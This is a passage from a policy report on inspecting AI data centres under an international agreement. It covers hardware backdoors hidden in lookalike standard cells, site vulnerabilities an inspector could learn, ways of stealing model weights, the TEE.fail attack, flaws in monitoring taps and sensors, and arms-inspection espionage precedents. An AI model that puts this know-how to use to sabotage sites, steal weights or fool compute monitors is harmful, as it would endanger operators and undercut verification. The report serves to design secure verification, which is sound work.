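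AI chips are much harder to check because they are larger and have finer circuits. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to image slightly less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. At that speed, one microscope would need more than three years to image an 800-square-millimetre processor, about the size of an H100. X-rays would leave the chip intact but show less detail. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that the industry still has no good way to produce X-ray images quickly in its own laboratories at resolutions finer than 500 nanometres.

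Sharper images might not solve the problem. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same four chips with a better comparison method and found every planted change. However, they also found that each chip's library of standard cells included pairs that looked practically identical in the images but did different things, usually because one gave the opposite output to the other. The 28-nanometre library had markedly more of these pairs than the others. The researchers used such pairs to design a backdoor in a small processor, and this kind of imaging could not reveal it.

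Dorschel and colleagues note that more sensitive microscopy could distinguish some of these pairs, but expect it to be expensive and difficult to use across a whole chip. Designers could avoid using the pairs in future products with little increase in size or loss of speed, but this would not help with the chips already in data centres.

Both studies assume that the original design is free of hidden functions and that someone altered it on the way to the factory or during manufacture. Inspectors could not assume the design was clean if the host state had influence over the designer. They would have to search it for hidden functions, as well as confirm that the chip matched it. The search would require the files in which engineers describe how the circuits work, which are among a chip designer's most valuable secrets. A competitor could use them to copy the chip or improve its own, and an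 attacker could search them for flaws.

The host may not have these design files. A Chinese operator could let inspectors destroy one of its Nvidia chips, but only Nvidia could provide the design. At an American site with the same chips, Chinese inspectors would be asking a private company to show its designs to a foreign competitor's government. Baker and colleagues think disclosure might do less damage than it seems, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading chip designs. But a designer would have little reason to hand over the rest.

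Baker and colleagues list several ways round the problem. Designers could publish their designs, or the host could use chips from a designer and factory that the inspecting party trusts. A secure computer could also compare the images with the design files and report only whether they match. But the inspecting party would have to trust that computer, whose chips could contain hidden functions too.

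They would also limit the examination to the small part of the chip that handles security. This would save time and expose much less of the design, but inspectors would need to confirm that the security component controlled the rest of the chip and was not a decoy. To speed up the examination, specialists could remove a different layer from each of several identical chips and scan them all at once. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, so this would require more microscopes and destroy more chips.

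Given these difficulties, an agreement that had to work soon should not depend on proving that an advanced chip has no hidden functions. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes an alternative in which each side would treat any chip it had not made as untrusted, even after an inspection. Network taps would record evidence of what the host's chips were doing, and devices from different makers would check each other's results. Inspectors would not need to examine the silicon or see the design files, but someone would have to watch the taps and their cables continuously.

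## What weaknesses could an inspection expose?

A vulnerability is a flaw or exposed point that an attacker could use to spy on, alter or disable a system or site. A rival that counts chips and traces cables learns how much computing a host has. If it also learned the host's vulnerabilities, it could work out how to steal the data on the chips or stop them from working.

Inspectors could notice a weakness, for instance by seeing that a door has no guard, or test it by trying the door. They could also create a new weakness by leaving a device behind or altering a machine.

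Inspectors cannot avoid noticing some weaknesses, because they cannot count the racks in a hall without seeing the rest of it. Testing for weaknesses is rarely part of their task. The main exception is the monitoring equipment, which both sides would want to test by attacking it before they trust it, but they can do that to copies in a laboratory. No check requires inspectors to create a weakness, but a visit gives them the opportunity, and installing an approved sensor looks much like planting an unapproved one.

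### What a trained visitor notices

The best public evidence of what visitors can notice comes from a November 2024 tour of a working data centre that housed AI computers for a very large cloud company. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, toured the site with former special-forces operators and intelligence professionals. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that such visitors ask who made the fire alarms and which company built the site. One former operator judged that an attacker could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. The site was worth more than $2 billion, and its head of security estimated that it would take at least six months to get it running again.

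Harris and Harris agreed to leave the component and the method out of the published version. They remark on how quickly and casually people with this experience find such weaknesses. One operator said that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack.

Nobody tried the attack. Readers cannot check the estimate because the sources are anonymous and the authors blacked out much of the text. The visitors had also come to look for weaknesses, and an inspector sent to count racks would probably notice less. But a state that chose its own inspectors could include someone with the same background. There are precedents for this in arms control.

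Taking away inspectors' phones and storage devices would only partly help, because a site's weak points are easy to remember. The research organisation RAND (2024) made a related point about protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them, but an engineer could remember the model's basic design.

### Kinds of weakness

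The table lists the main kinds of vulnerability information and the parts of an inspection that could expose them.

| Kind | How it helps an attacker | When an inspector might learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Site layout and guarding | Shows ways in and gaps in protection | On any visit, or from a rack map |
| Power and cooling equipment | Shows which losses would stop the site for longest | When confirming that chips are off |
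| Firmware versions | Shows which published flaws still work | When checking the identity of chips |
| Management networks | Shows how to reach many machines at once | When reading the operator's logs |
| Leaking signals | Shows where to collect data without breaking in | When placing or reading sensors |
| Staff routines | Shows whom to approach and when few people are on duty | Through escorts, interviews and repeat visits |
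| Monitoring devices | Offers a flaw that may exist at every inspected site | When installing or servicing them |

A data centre's layout can reveal weaknesses because security tends to be uneven. Harris and Harris found that visitors often struggle to photograph the computer halls, while operators leave other obvious openings. Visitors may also see things nearby that are unrelated to AI, so Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites.

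A large site depends on a fairly small amount of power and cooling equipment. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), losing cooling systems, transformers or generators can take large groups of computers offline. Harris and Harris write that buyers wait years for many critical parts. An inspector who learned which item had no spare would know which loss would hurt the host most. Inspectors can confirm that chips are off without knowing about spares or suppliers.

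Knowing firmware versions helps attackers because owners are often slow to install fixes. RAND gives the example of SamSam, ransomware that criminals used between 2015 and 2018, which relied on flaws researchers had identified between 2010 and 2012. An attacker with a list of a site's firmware versions could look up which flaws remained unfixed there, and a single flaw might affect thousands of identical machines. The list loses most of its value to attackers if the host updates its firmware promptly.

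The management network is attractive to attackers because it reaches almost everything in the data centre. The small controller in each server keeps running when the server is switched off, and it has privileged access to the rest of the machine. Harris and Harris report that the Taiwanese company ASPEED makes 70 per cent of these controller chips, so a flaw in its products could affect much of the industry. They also worry about the small industrial computers that run power and cooling equipment. Inspectors may need records from these systems, but they can read a copy without connecting anything to the network. To confirm that a server is off, checking its power supply is safer than relying on a report from its controller.

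Working electronics give off radio waves, sound and vibration, and their power use varies with what they are doing. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct data from these signals. Harris and Harris watched a demonstration in which hackers worked out the architecture of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption alone. They think some states may be able to extract a model's weights in a similar way under certain conditions, but their evidence is secret. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about how practical such attacks are.

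This is a problem for verification, because inspectors may want the same power readings to check a declared workload. A small model on a single machine is far easier to analyse than a large one spread over thousands of chips, so the demonstration does not prove that a site's electricity meter would expose a leading model. The demonstration is still a good reason to prefer the coarsest reading that is enough for the inspectors' check. Shielding would help, but Harris and Harris say that builders have to include much of it in the original design. Edouard Harris told TIME that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because their owners cannot bring them up to the necessary standard (*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*).

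Staff can be a weakness too. RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Inspectors who came every month would get to know their escorts, learn who could open which doors and see when the site was short-staffed. An escort with enough authority could give them the access they need without revealing the shift pattern or who else holds the keys.

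### Touching the equipment

Inspectors usually need closer contact to test or create a weakness than to notice one. RAND's 2024 study is still the most detailed public account of what such contact could allow. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways to steal model weights, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Seven involve unauthorised physical access, including leaving a portable device on the premises. Another involves access that the organisation has approved, which would include an inspection.

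The study also proposes five levels of security, each with stricter rules about who and what may enter:

- **Level 2:** the operator restricts visits and records them.
- **Level 3:** staff also search the premises regularly for unauthorised devices.
- **Level 4:** nobody may bring a device near the systems that store the weights.
- **Level 5:** everyone works under supervision, and staff inspect devices rigorously.

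Level 5 is meant to stop most of the highest-priority operations by the most capable states, and RAND concluded that no one could yet achieve it. The United States and China, which would be the most likely to send inspectors under a treaty, are also among the states best able to mount such operations. A host could apply the visitor rules anyway, since supervision and searches need no new technology. It would have to examine everything the inspectors brought, because even ordinary-looking items can be dangerous. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

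RAND's study covers only the theft of weights. Harris and Harris criticise it for leaving out attacks meant to disable or destroy a site, which they consider cheap and very damaging. RAND later extended its approach to algorithmic insights, a company's ideas about how to build and train models, and identified 44 ways to steal them. These ideas are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation. An inspector would be more likely to learn them by interviewing researchers or reading code than by opening a rack.

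The experts in the 2024 study overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step in protecting weights. A processor with this feature keeps data encrypted in memory while working on it, and can prove which software it is running. RAND judged that the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat these protections on current Intel and AMD processors.

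An inspector left alone with a server might therefore reach data that the host thought was safe. But the finding is at least as important for the inspecting party, because the host always has physical access and could use it to forge the proof of which software is running. Both sides therefore have an interest in ensuring that nobody opens a server unobserved.

An inspector can look for signs of tampering without defeating any of the host's defences. But if the inspector connects a device, the host cannot tell by watching what the device is doing inside the machine.

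### Flaws in the monitoring devices

Some of the most serious vulnerabilities could come from the verification equipment. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring might require a sensor or network tap for every AI chip, or millions of devices in total. If they all had the same design, one flaw could expose every monitored site in every participating country.

These devices are easier to optimise for security than AI chips, which also have to be fast. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that specialised security hardware has a poor record. They propose that both sides vet the devices and that outside teams attack the designs before anyone depends on them.

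Network taps can check the traffic between chips only if it is unencrypted or the host shares the key. A host that normally encrypts this traffic would have to weaken one of its own protections, and an attacker who took over the tap might be able to read everything that passed through it. A basic power sensor exposes much less because it doesn't read the traffic or interfere with the computers. One sensor per rack might be enough if inspectors could accept a larger margin of error.

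The host could use a flaw in a device to send false readings, and the inspecting party could use it to spy. Whoever found the flaw first would be tempted to keep it secret, so an agreement would need rules on reporting flaws.

Some devices could also let the MIRI draft's Executive Council switch chips off remotely. An attacker who gained control of such a device could shut down the chips without finding any other weakness. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of them. This requirement would protect a host against one government acting alone within the rules, but not against someone who bypassed the approval system.

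### Would inspections help a rival choose its targets?

A host may suspect that a rival wants to inspect its data centres to learn how to attack them. For example, Harris and Harris want any US government superintelligence project to be part of an intelligence effort that "disrupts similar projects by adversaries". A Chinese official who read this could reasonably wonder whether American inspectors would be checking compliance or preparing sabotage.

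The MIRI draft goes further and makes exposure to attack part of the design. It would keep chips in declared facilities partly because chips in one place are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". Scher and colleagues argue that a state will be less tempted to break the agreement and rush to build superintelligence if it expects that others could stop it. The draft also says that inspectors might need to be able to reach every large group of chips from an international airport within 12 hours.

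Harris and Harris want American sites to be secure while the United States disrupts its rivals' projects. Under the MIRI draft, both sides would be exposed, which each might accept in return for being able to stop the other. But information about how to disable a data centre would be just as useful in a war over something else, and a rival would still have it if the agreement collapsed. A state that intended to comply could still refuse inspections for this reason. The draft partly addresses this by allowing less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites, although Scher and colleagues admit that other parties might see this as unfair.

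One reply is that rivals already know where the big sites are. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* notes that this lets a rival find, measure and damage a country's AI capacity.

Iran did not need an arms inspection to find the three Amazon data centres in the Middle East that its drones damaged on 1 March 2026. Brookings reports that the strikes caused structural damage and cut off power, and that the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. It also says that data centres are costly to conceal, and that even expensive defences may not reliably stop repeated attacks by cheap drones.

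The reply is much weaker for smaller or deliberately hidden sites. Baker and colleagues point out that satellites would struggle to find a data centre that was under water or well disguised. If inspectors visited such a site after a tip-off, they would confirm its location for any later attack. A military that ran ordinary computing there and had broken no rule would not welcome this.

Some attacks also require more than an address. A state can aim missiles or drones at the building or at equipment visible from above, but to stop the computers quietly it needs to know which component matters, how to reach it and how long a replacement would take. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that most American and Chinese data centres are inside their own countries, which gives them some protection. An open attack on one of them could start a war between nuclear powers. Covert sabotage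 is therefore the more plausible threat in peacetime, and it is the kind of attack in which an inspector's knowledge would help an attacker most. Harris and Harris accept that no site can be impenetrable, and would aim for enough security that the victim could identify the attacker and threaten to retaliate.

Rivals may already have some of this knowledge. TIME reports that Harris and Harris learned of an attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property. Many sites also contain Chinese-made power equipment, whose manufacturers know its weaknesses better than an inspector would. Some AI companies share buildings with other customers, and Lawfare warns that this could let an adversary get in and compromise equipment. A supervised visit by named inspectors might add little to the danger at such a site, but it could be a rival's best opportunity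 at a building that only one company uses and where staff and suppliers are carefully vetted.

The harm also depends on how quickly the host can fix the weaknesses inspectors see. It can update firmware or put a guard on a door within days, and it could hire its own team of former attackers to find such problems before the first visit. The host has most reason to hide weaknesses it cannot fix quickly, such as a building's location or the lack of a spare part that takes years to arrive.

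## Have arms inspectors been used to gather intelligence?

Governments have feared spying by arms inspectors since the early Cold War, and in at least one case they were right. In 1999, American officials admitted that the United States had obtained intelligence on Iraq's security services while helping a United Nations inspection team. They would neither confirm nor deny a more serious allegation, that American agents had hidden listening equipment in the team's camera system. The Soviet Union and Iran voiced similar suspicions in other disputes, but there is much less public evidence to support them. American and Russian inspectors still visited each other's missile bases for years, although each side assumed that the other's inspectors would report whatever they saw.

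### The test-ban talks of 1963

Between 1958 and 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) explains that the usual American figure of 20 visits a year was based on checking a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory.

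According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three visits in August 1960 but withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again offered two or three in December 1962. He believed that an American negotiator had mentioned two to four in a conversation without an interpreter, but the negotiator insisted that he had said eight to ten. By April 1963 the West wanted seven visits and the Soviet Union would accept three, according to a joint letter from President Kennedy and the British prime minister reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). Burr and Montford add that Kennedy would consider six or even five.

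In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable precaution to stop inspectors from spying on the way to a site. They would only need to confirm that they had reached the right place and to move freely within a limited area. But Soviet suspicion of inspections had some basis, because Kennedy's predecessor, Dwight Eisenhower, had seen them partly as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers".

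On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would no longer accept even one inspection. Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* records the exchange that followed. Harriman repeated that the United States had no espionage aims, and Khrushchev compared the United States to a cat that promised to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room. Khrushchev replied that the cat would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

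Three weeks later, the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes.

It is hard to know how much fear of espionage contributed to this outcome. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", which suggests he was hiding a general military weakness more than any particular site. But the sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, and Kennedy faced opposition from his own military chiefs. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The United States had also overestimated how hard it was to tell tests from earthquakes, according to Burr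 and Montford, so it may have asked for more visits than it needed.

Khrushchev agreed to "black boxes", unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil, even while he refused all inspectors. He evidently thought instruments were less dangerous than inspectors, but events in Iraq thirty years later gave reason to doubt this.

### UNSCOM and the listening equipment in Iraq

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who first led it, explained in Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000) that the Council had not wanted a permanent bureaucracy, so governments lent many of the staff. They signed UN contracts, but some may have kept other loyalties. According to the NZ Herald, Åke Sellström, a Swedish former inspector,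 told Swedish television that some colleagues had probably spied for their governments. He recalled one who made too many copies of documents and others who broke the rules by going to their embassies at night.

UNSCOM turned to intelligence services because Iraq was hiding weapons, and the units that hid them also guarded President Saddam Hussein. Inspectors wanted to overhear those units' radio messages. Scott Ritter, an American inspector, persuaded Israel's intelligence agency, the Mossad, to supply scanners, which inspectors at first carried around Iraq in backpacks, according to Time. They had to send the recordings for decoding to Israel and Britain, and later to the US National Security Agency.

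In March 1998, the United States took over the operation and installed automatic equipment. A press report archived by CASI, a group that campaigned against sanctions on Iraq, gives two explanations. Ritter accused Washington of pushing Britain and Israel out to gain full control of the intelligence. US officials said UNSCOM's leaders feared for the inspectors' lives if Iraq found the portable scanners.

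In January 1999, the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that this eavesdropping had given the United States information on Saddam's security services that helped it choose targets for air strikes the previous month. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed the equipment at UNSCOM's request. It also confirmed that it had passed the relevant intercepts to Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept the rest.

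Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that officials described the intelligence as a by-product of the inspectors' work. According to CBS News, a White House spokesman denied that the United States had used intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM for "regime-change activities". In RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999), Butler said, "Are we spies? Absolutely not!" Much of this dispute is about motive, because the administration did not deny that it had kept material the inspectors never saw.

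The more serious allegation came two months later. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and for three years inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, radio relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad instead. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (Gellman, 1999) cites documents and unnamed US officials who said the technicians who built the relays were American intelligence operatives. They allegedly hid antennas in the stations, put some near important military links, and intercepted ordinary army communications that had little to do with banned weapons. The officials considered the risk that the operation would discredit arms control, but thought it was unlikely to be discovered.

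Ekeus did not believe the story. He told Gellman that the stations stood in the open and that Iraqi technicians took them apart so often that they would have found anything out of place. Butler was less sure, and reportedly said in private that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that both men and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, denied knowing of such an operation. In January a senior American official had said that the United States put no agents of its own on UN teams, but by March government spokesmen would not repeat that denial.

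Ekeus later became more critical, and in the Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors* he accused the United States of seeking information on Iraq's security services, its conventional forces and Saddam's whereabouts. His accusation makes the general charge of misuse more credible, because he had often criticised Iraq as well, but it does not confirm that anyone hid antennas in the relays.

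If Gellman's sources were right, the worst abuse took place in UNSCOM's routine monitoring of known sites, the part of its work that Iraq resisted least. Ekeus said in 2000 that this monitoring had caused few complaints, while searches of undeclared sites led to confrontations. A host that concentrated on inspectors' actions during searches could have overlooked the equipment they left behind.

Iraq stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, before the newspaper reports appeared, so the reports cannot have caused the breakdown, but they did make it harder to revive UNSCOM. In March 1999, a review panel advised the UN Security Council that a future body should employ its own staff where possible and obtain monitoring technology independently. It also said the body's relationship with intelligence agencies should be "one-way only", so that governments could supply information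 but get none in return.

In December 1999, the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which recruited inspectors directly and adopted the one-way rule. UNMOVIC's inspectors spent less than four months in Iraq before the invasion of March 2003, so the reforms had only a short test. The reforms dealt better with the intercepts that Washington had kept than with the alleged antennas, because a rule about sharing cannot stop a government from taking information through a device that the inspectors do not understand.

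### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

The IAEA employs its own inspectors, but Iran has repeatedly accused it of letting information reach hostile states. In September 2012, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, Fereydoun Abbasi, told the IAEA's annual conference that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated it. He said that explosives had cut the power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant that August, and that inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit the next morning. The timing alone does not prove that the two events were connected, but anyone inside the plant that day could have seen the effects of the sabotage.

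In June 2025, Iranian media said that documents taken from Israel showed the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, some of whom were later killed. This claim rests on Iran's own account of the documents. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, accused Iran of having obtained confidential IAEA documents some years earlier. If he was right, the agency had failed to protect its information from the state it was inspecting.

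On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. Iranian officials said that the agency's latest report had prepared the way for war. Grossi, the agency's head, replied that the report contained nothing new and that nobody could believe it had caused the conflict. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that inspectors have not reached key nuclear facilities since the June 2025 war, in which the United States also took part. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June, Grossi said a US-Iranian deal required access, but Tehran kept key sites closed until a final agreement, according to the Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. In September, Grossi said his inspectors had had virtually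 no access to any Iranian facility for six months, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026).

The reasons Iran gave in 2026 concerned the war more than leaks. The head of its nuclear agency ruled out visits to damaged sites until the two sides agreed on a protocol for wartime inspections, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). Two weeks later, Iran called routine inspections under attack "materially impracticable", according to Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, so these articles are good evidence of Iran's position but not of what the IAEA did.

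After a plant has been bombed, even an inspector who leaked nothing could help an attacker, because an accurate report would show which equipment had survived and the IAEA's member states would learn of it through normal channels. That gives the state a reason to refuse inspection, but a state that wanted to hide nuclear material would have just as much reason. Outsiders cannot tell from the refusal alone which motive matters more.

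### Inspections that continued despite suspicion

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspected each other under the INF, START and New START treaties. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and the two countries carried out 328 between 2011 and 2020. The inspectors worked for the rival government and took their findings home, much as Khrushchev had feared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no known major failure of verification under the three treaties. Inspections, satellites and other intelligence sources helped detect the few known attempts at serious violations.

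The table compares these inspections with those in Iraq and Iran. It leaves out the 1963 proposal because no inspections took place.

| | Iraq, 1991–1998 | Iran | US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' employer | UN, with many staff on loan from governments | IAEA | The rival government |
| Instruments | UN cameras with American-built relays; Israeli and American listening equipment | IAEA cameras, seals and measuring equipment | Mostly simple measuring tools |
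| Who received the data | UNSCOM and, for intercepts, several intelligence services | IAEA, which reports to member states; Iran alleges leaks to Israel | The rival government, openly |
| Was the host hiding violations? | Yes | The IAEA's board found Iran in breach | A few known attempts |

Rival governments were able to inspect each other's sites, while working for an international body did not guarantee that inspectors served only the treaty. Reciprocity probably helps to explain this. If a government had abused its access to Russian bases, it could have lost that access, and Russia could have abused its own access in return. Iraq and Iran had no such leverage, because they had no right to inspect the countries they suspected of spying on them.

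The missile inspectors also had a narrower task, and the treaties set out procedures to protect the host's secrets. The two sides built trust gradually, inspecting intermediate-range missiles before the long-range ones that mattered more to them. Even so, the arrangement depended on tolerable relations between the two sides. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, during its war in Ukraine.

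### What applies to data centres

Visits between the United States and China could be reciprocal, unlike the inspections in Iraq. Visits to a third country that hosted AI chips would be more like the Iraqi or Iranian cases unless that country could also send inspectors abroad. A state that thought it was behind might refuse even reciprocal inspections. China could reason as Khrushchev did and reject inspections that would reveal a shortage of chips, even if it intended to obey every limit.

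The relay stations are the closest precedent for data-centre inspections. Like the relays, network taps and power sensors would stay on site after the inspectors left, send data out and need regular maintenance. A tap would be even more useful to a spy than a camera relay because it reads the host's own traffic. UNSCOM's director of operations clashed repeatedly with the American engineer who designed the relays, because the engineer told the commission so little about his work. At a data centre, both sides would have to understand the devices well enough to notice an extra function, and recheck them after every repair.

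Who employs the inspectors matters less if governments receive all the findings. UNMOVIC's one-way rule would have kept its findings from intelligence agencies, whereas the MIRI draft would give Washington and Beijing all the findings. Replacing American and Chinese inspectors with international staff would therefore do little to stop either government from using the information for other purposes. Daley adds that a rival with better AI analysis can infer more from the same records, so the host cannot be sure how much it has disclosed.

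Missile inspections are a poorer guide to checks on workloads, because a thief can copy a model's weights but not a missile. The missiles also belonged to the governments that signed the treaties, whereas many data centres hold private companies' secrets. IAEA inspections of commercial nuclear plants are a closer comparison in this respect.

The negotiators of an AI agreement could also follow the example of the 1963 treaty and leave out whatever they could not check without intrusive visits. For instance, they might limit the number of chips but not the workloads. Burr and Montford point out that the 1963 treaty made underground tests routine and so helped the two powers continue developing weapons. Similarly, under a limit on chips alone, each side could keep training more capable models in data centres whose chips the other had already counted.

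## How can a visit be arranged so that inspectors see only what they need?

Arms-control treaties let hosts cover equipment, keep some rooms shut and choose the inspectors' route, as long as the inspectors can still check what they came to check. Negotiators call this managed access. Chemical and nuclear inspections have written rules for it, and American and Russian missile inspectors followed similar rules for years. Most of these rules would work for checking which chips a data centre holds. They would help less in checking what the chips compute, because that evidence is inside the machines the host wants to cover.

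### What the chemical and nuclear rules allow

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has detailed rules for challenge inspections. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces them. The host may clear papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings, or rooms in a sensitive building, rather than go through them all. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

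A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way, such as lifting part of a shroud or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. Inspectors also have a duty to begin with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable, look only for facts related to the suspected violation, and keep nothing that proves irrelevant.

For data centres, the most useful of these rules is the host's duty to offer another way to answer the inspectors' questions. Without it, a host could cover whatever it liked and call the visit complete. A host that refused to let inspectors into a hall of unreleased chips would have to offer an alternative, such as bringing servers of the inspectors' choice to the door.

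Two of the chemical rules would work badly at a data centre. At a chemical plant, the computers usually have little to do with the inspectors' question, so logging them off doesn't hinder the inspection. At a data centre, inspectors could still count the chips after a log-off, but they could lose the evidence of what the chips were doing. The deadline for access is also too long, because the host has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before it must let them into the site. Chemical traces can last that long, but a host could stop a training run and delete its records within minutes. Even the 24 hours in the MIRI draft would leave time for that, though not for removing thousands of racks unnoticed.

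States have little experience of using these rules in a real dispute. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still described such a request as "uncharted territory" 23 years after the convention took effect. The rules are therefore weak evidence of how well inspectors can work around shrouds and locked doors when a host is trying to deceive them, though they are good evidence of what governments would sign. OTA, a research office of the US Congress, concluded in 1993 that chemical inspectors could not gather enough information without some risk to trade secrets, but that companies could reduce the risk by preparing in advance.

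Nuclear inspectors have more practice. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War showed that the IAEA needed better ways to find hidden activity, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a US government analysis. This led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the agency access to more places. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already working at the site.

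Under the Additional Protocol, a state may ask for managed access to stop the spread of information that would help others build nuclear weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets (IAEA guidance, 2014). The IAEA must agree to make arrangements when a state asks (NNSA, *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics*, 2021), but the arrangements must not stop inspectors from achieving the purpose of the visit.

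States also have to tell the IAEA in advance where they expect to need managed access. An AI agreement should copy this by requiring hosts to mark sensitive halls in the register, so that they could not wait until inspectors asked to open a rack before claiming it held secrets.

### Counting warheads under covers

Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors had to count the warheads on each other's missiles without learning how the warheads were built. Inspectors picked a missile, the host covered its warheads, and the inspectors counted the objects under the covers. The earlier START I treaty let inspectors confirm only that a missile carried no more than the maximum number assigned to its type. New START was the first to verify the actual number, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

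The host needed privacy to fit the covers, which gave it a chance to remove a warhead. Under START I, the host could choose where to prepare the front of the missile for viewing, according to the US State Department's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections*. An American negotiating draft for New START, leaked as WikiLeaks' *cable 09STATE95978*, dealt with this by letting inspectors watch or seal every exit during the preparation. No vehicle or container could leave until they had inspected it or declined to. The covers also could not hide the number of warheads.

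Inspectors also had to check the covers. For Russia's SS-25 missile, a START I document on the US Department of Defense website provided for extra measurements, visual checks and seals to confirm that the host had fitted the cover in the same way as at an earlier demonstration.

Inspectors at a data centre could count covered objects to show that a rack held no extra chips, but to show that the declared chips were really there, they would also need to check the identity of a sample. New START set a maximum number of warheads, so a host gained nothing by having inspectors count a covered dummy as real. But a host that had secretly moved AI chips to another site would gain from a dummy, because it would make the register look correct.

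### Stopping at the factory gate

American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory lived outside the fence and could check that no banned SS-20s were leaving without learning the Soviet Union's production secrets. The factory had stopped making the SS-20 but still assembled the SS-25, which was legal under the INF Treaty and looked very similar from outside. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25, so inspectors could distinguish the two by measuring the missile inside its closed canister as it left on a railcar.

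They could also choose a canister to be opened eight times a year. The Soviet Union could not know which canister they would pick, so it could not safely hide a banned missile in any. Soviet inspectors had comparable rights outside a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, where they could stop, measure and weigh large vehicles.

The Moscow Times (2015) reports that the Americans declared the scanner at Votkinsk ready in February 1990, but the Soviets disagreed because they were concerned about its settings and powerful X-rays. An instrument that can measure a missile through its canister may also show parts that the host never agreed to reveal, so both sides have to agree on the settings as well as the machine.

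Gate checks would be harder at a data centre because AI chips are far smaller than missiles. Many more vehicles could carry them, and inspectors would have to look inside more of the loads. Scher and colleagues also considered monitoring a site's power use, heat and network traffic from outside. They concluded that this would give some clues about what the chips were doing, but not enough assurance.

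### Before the inspectors arrive

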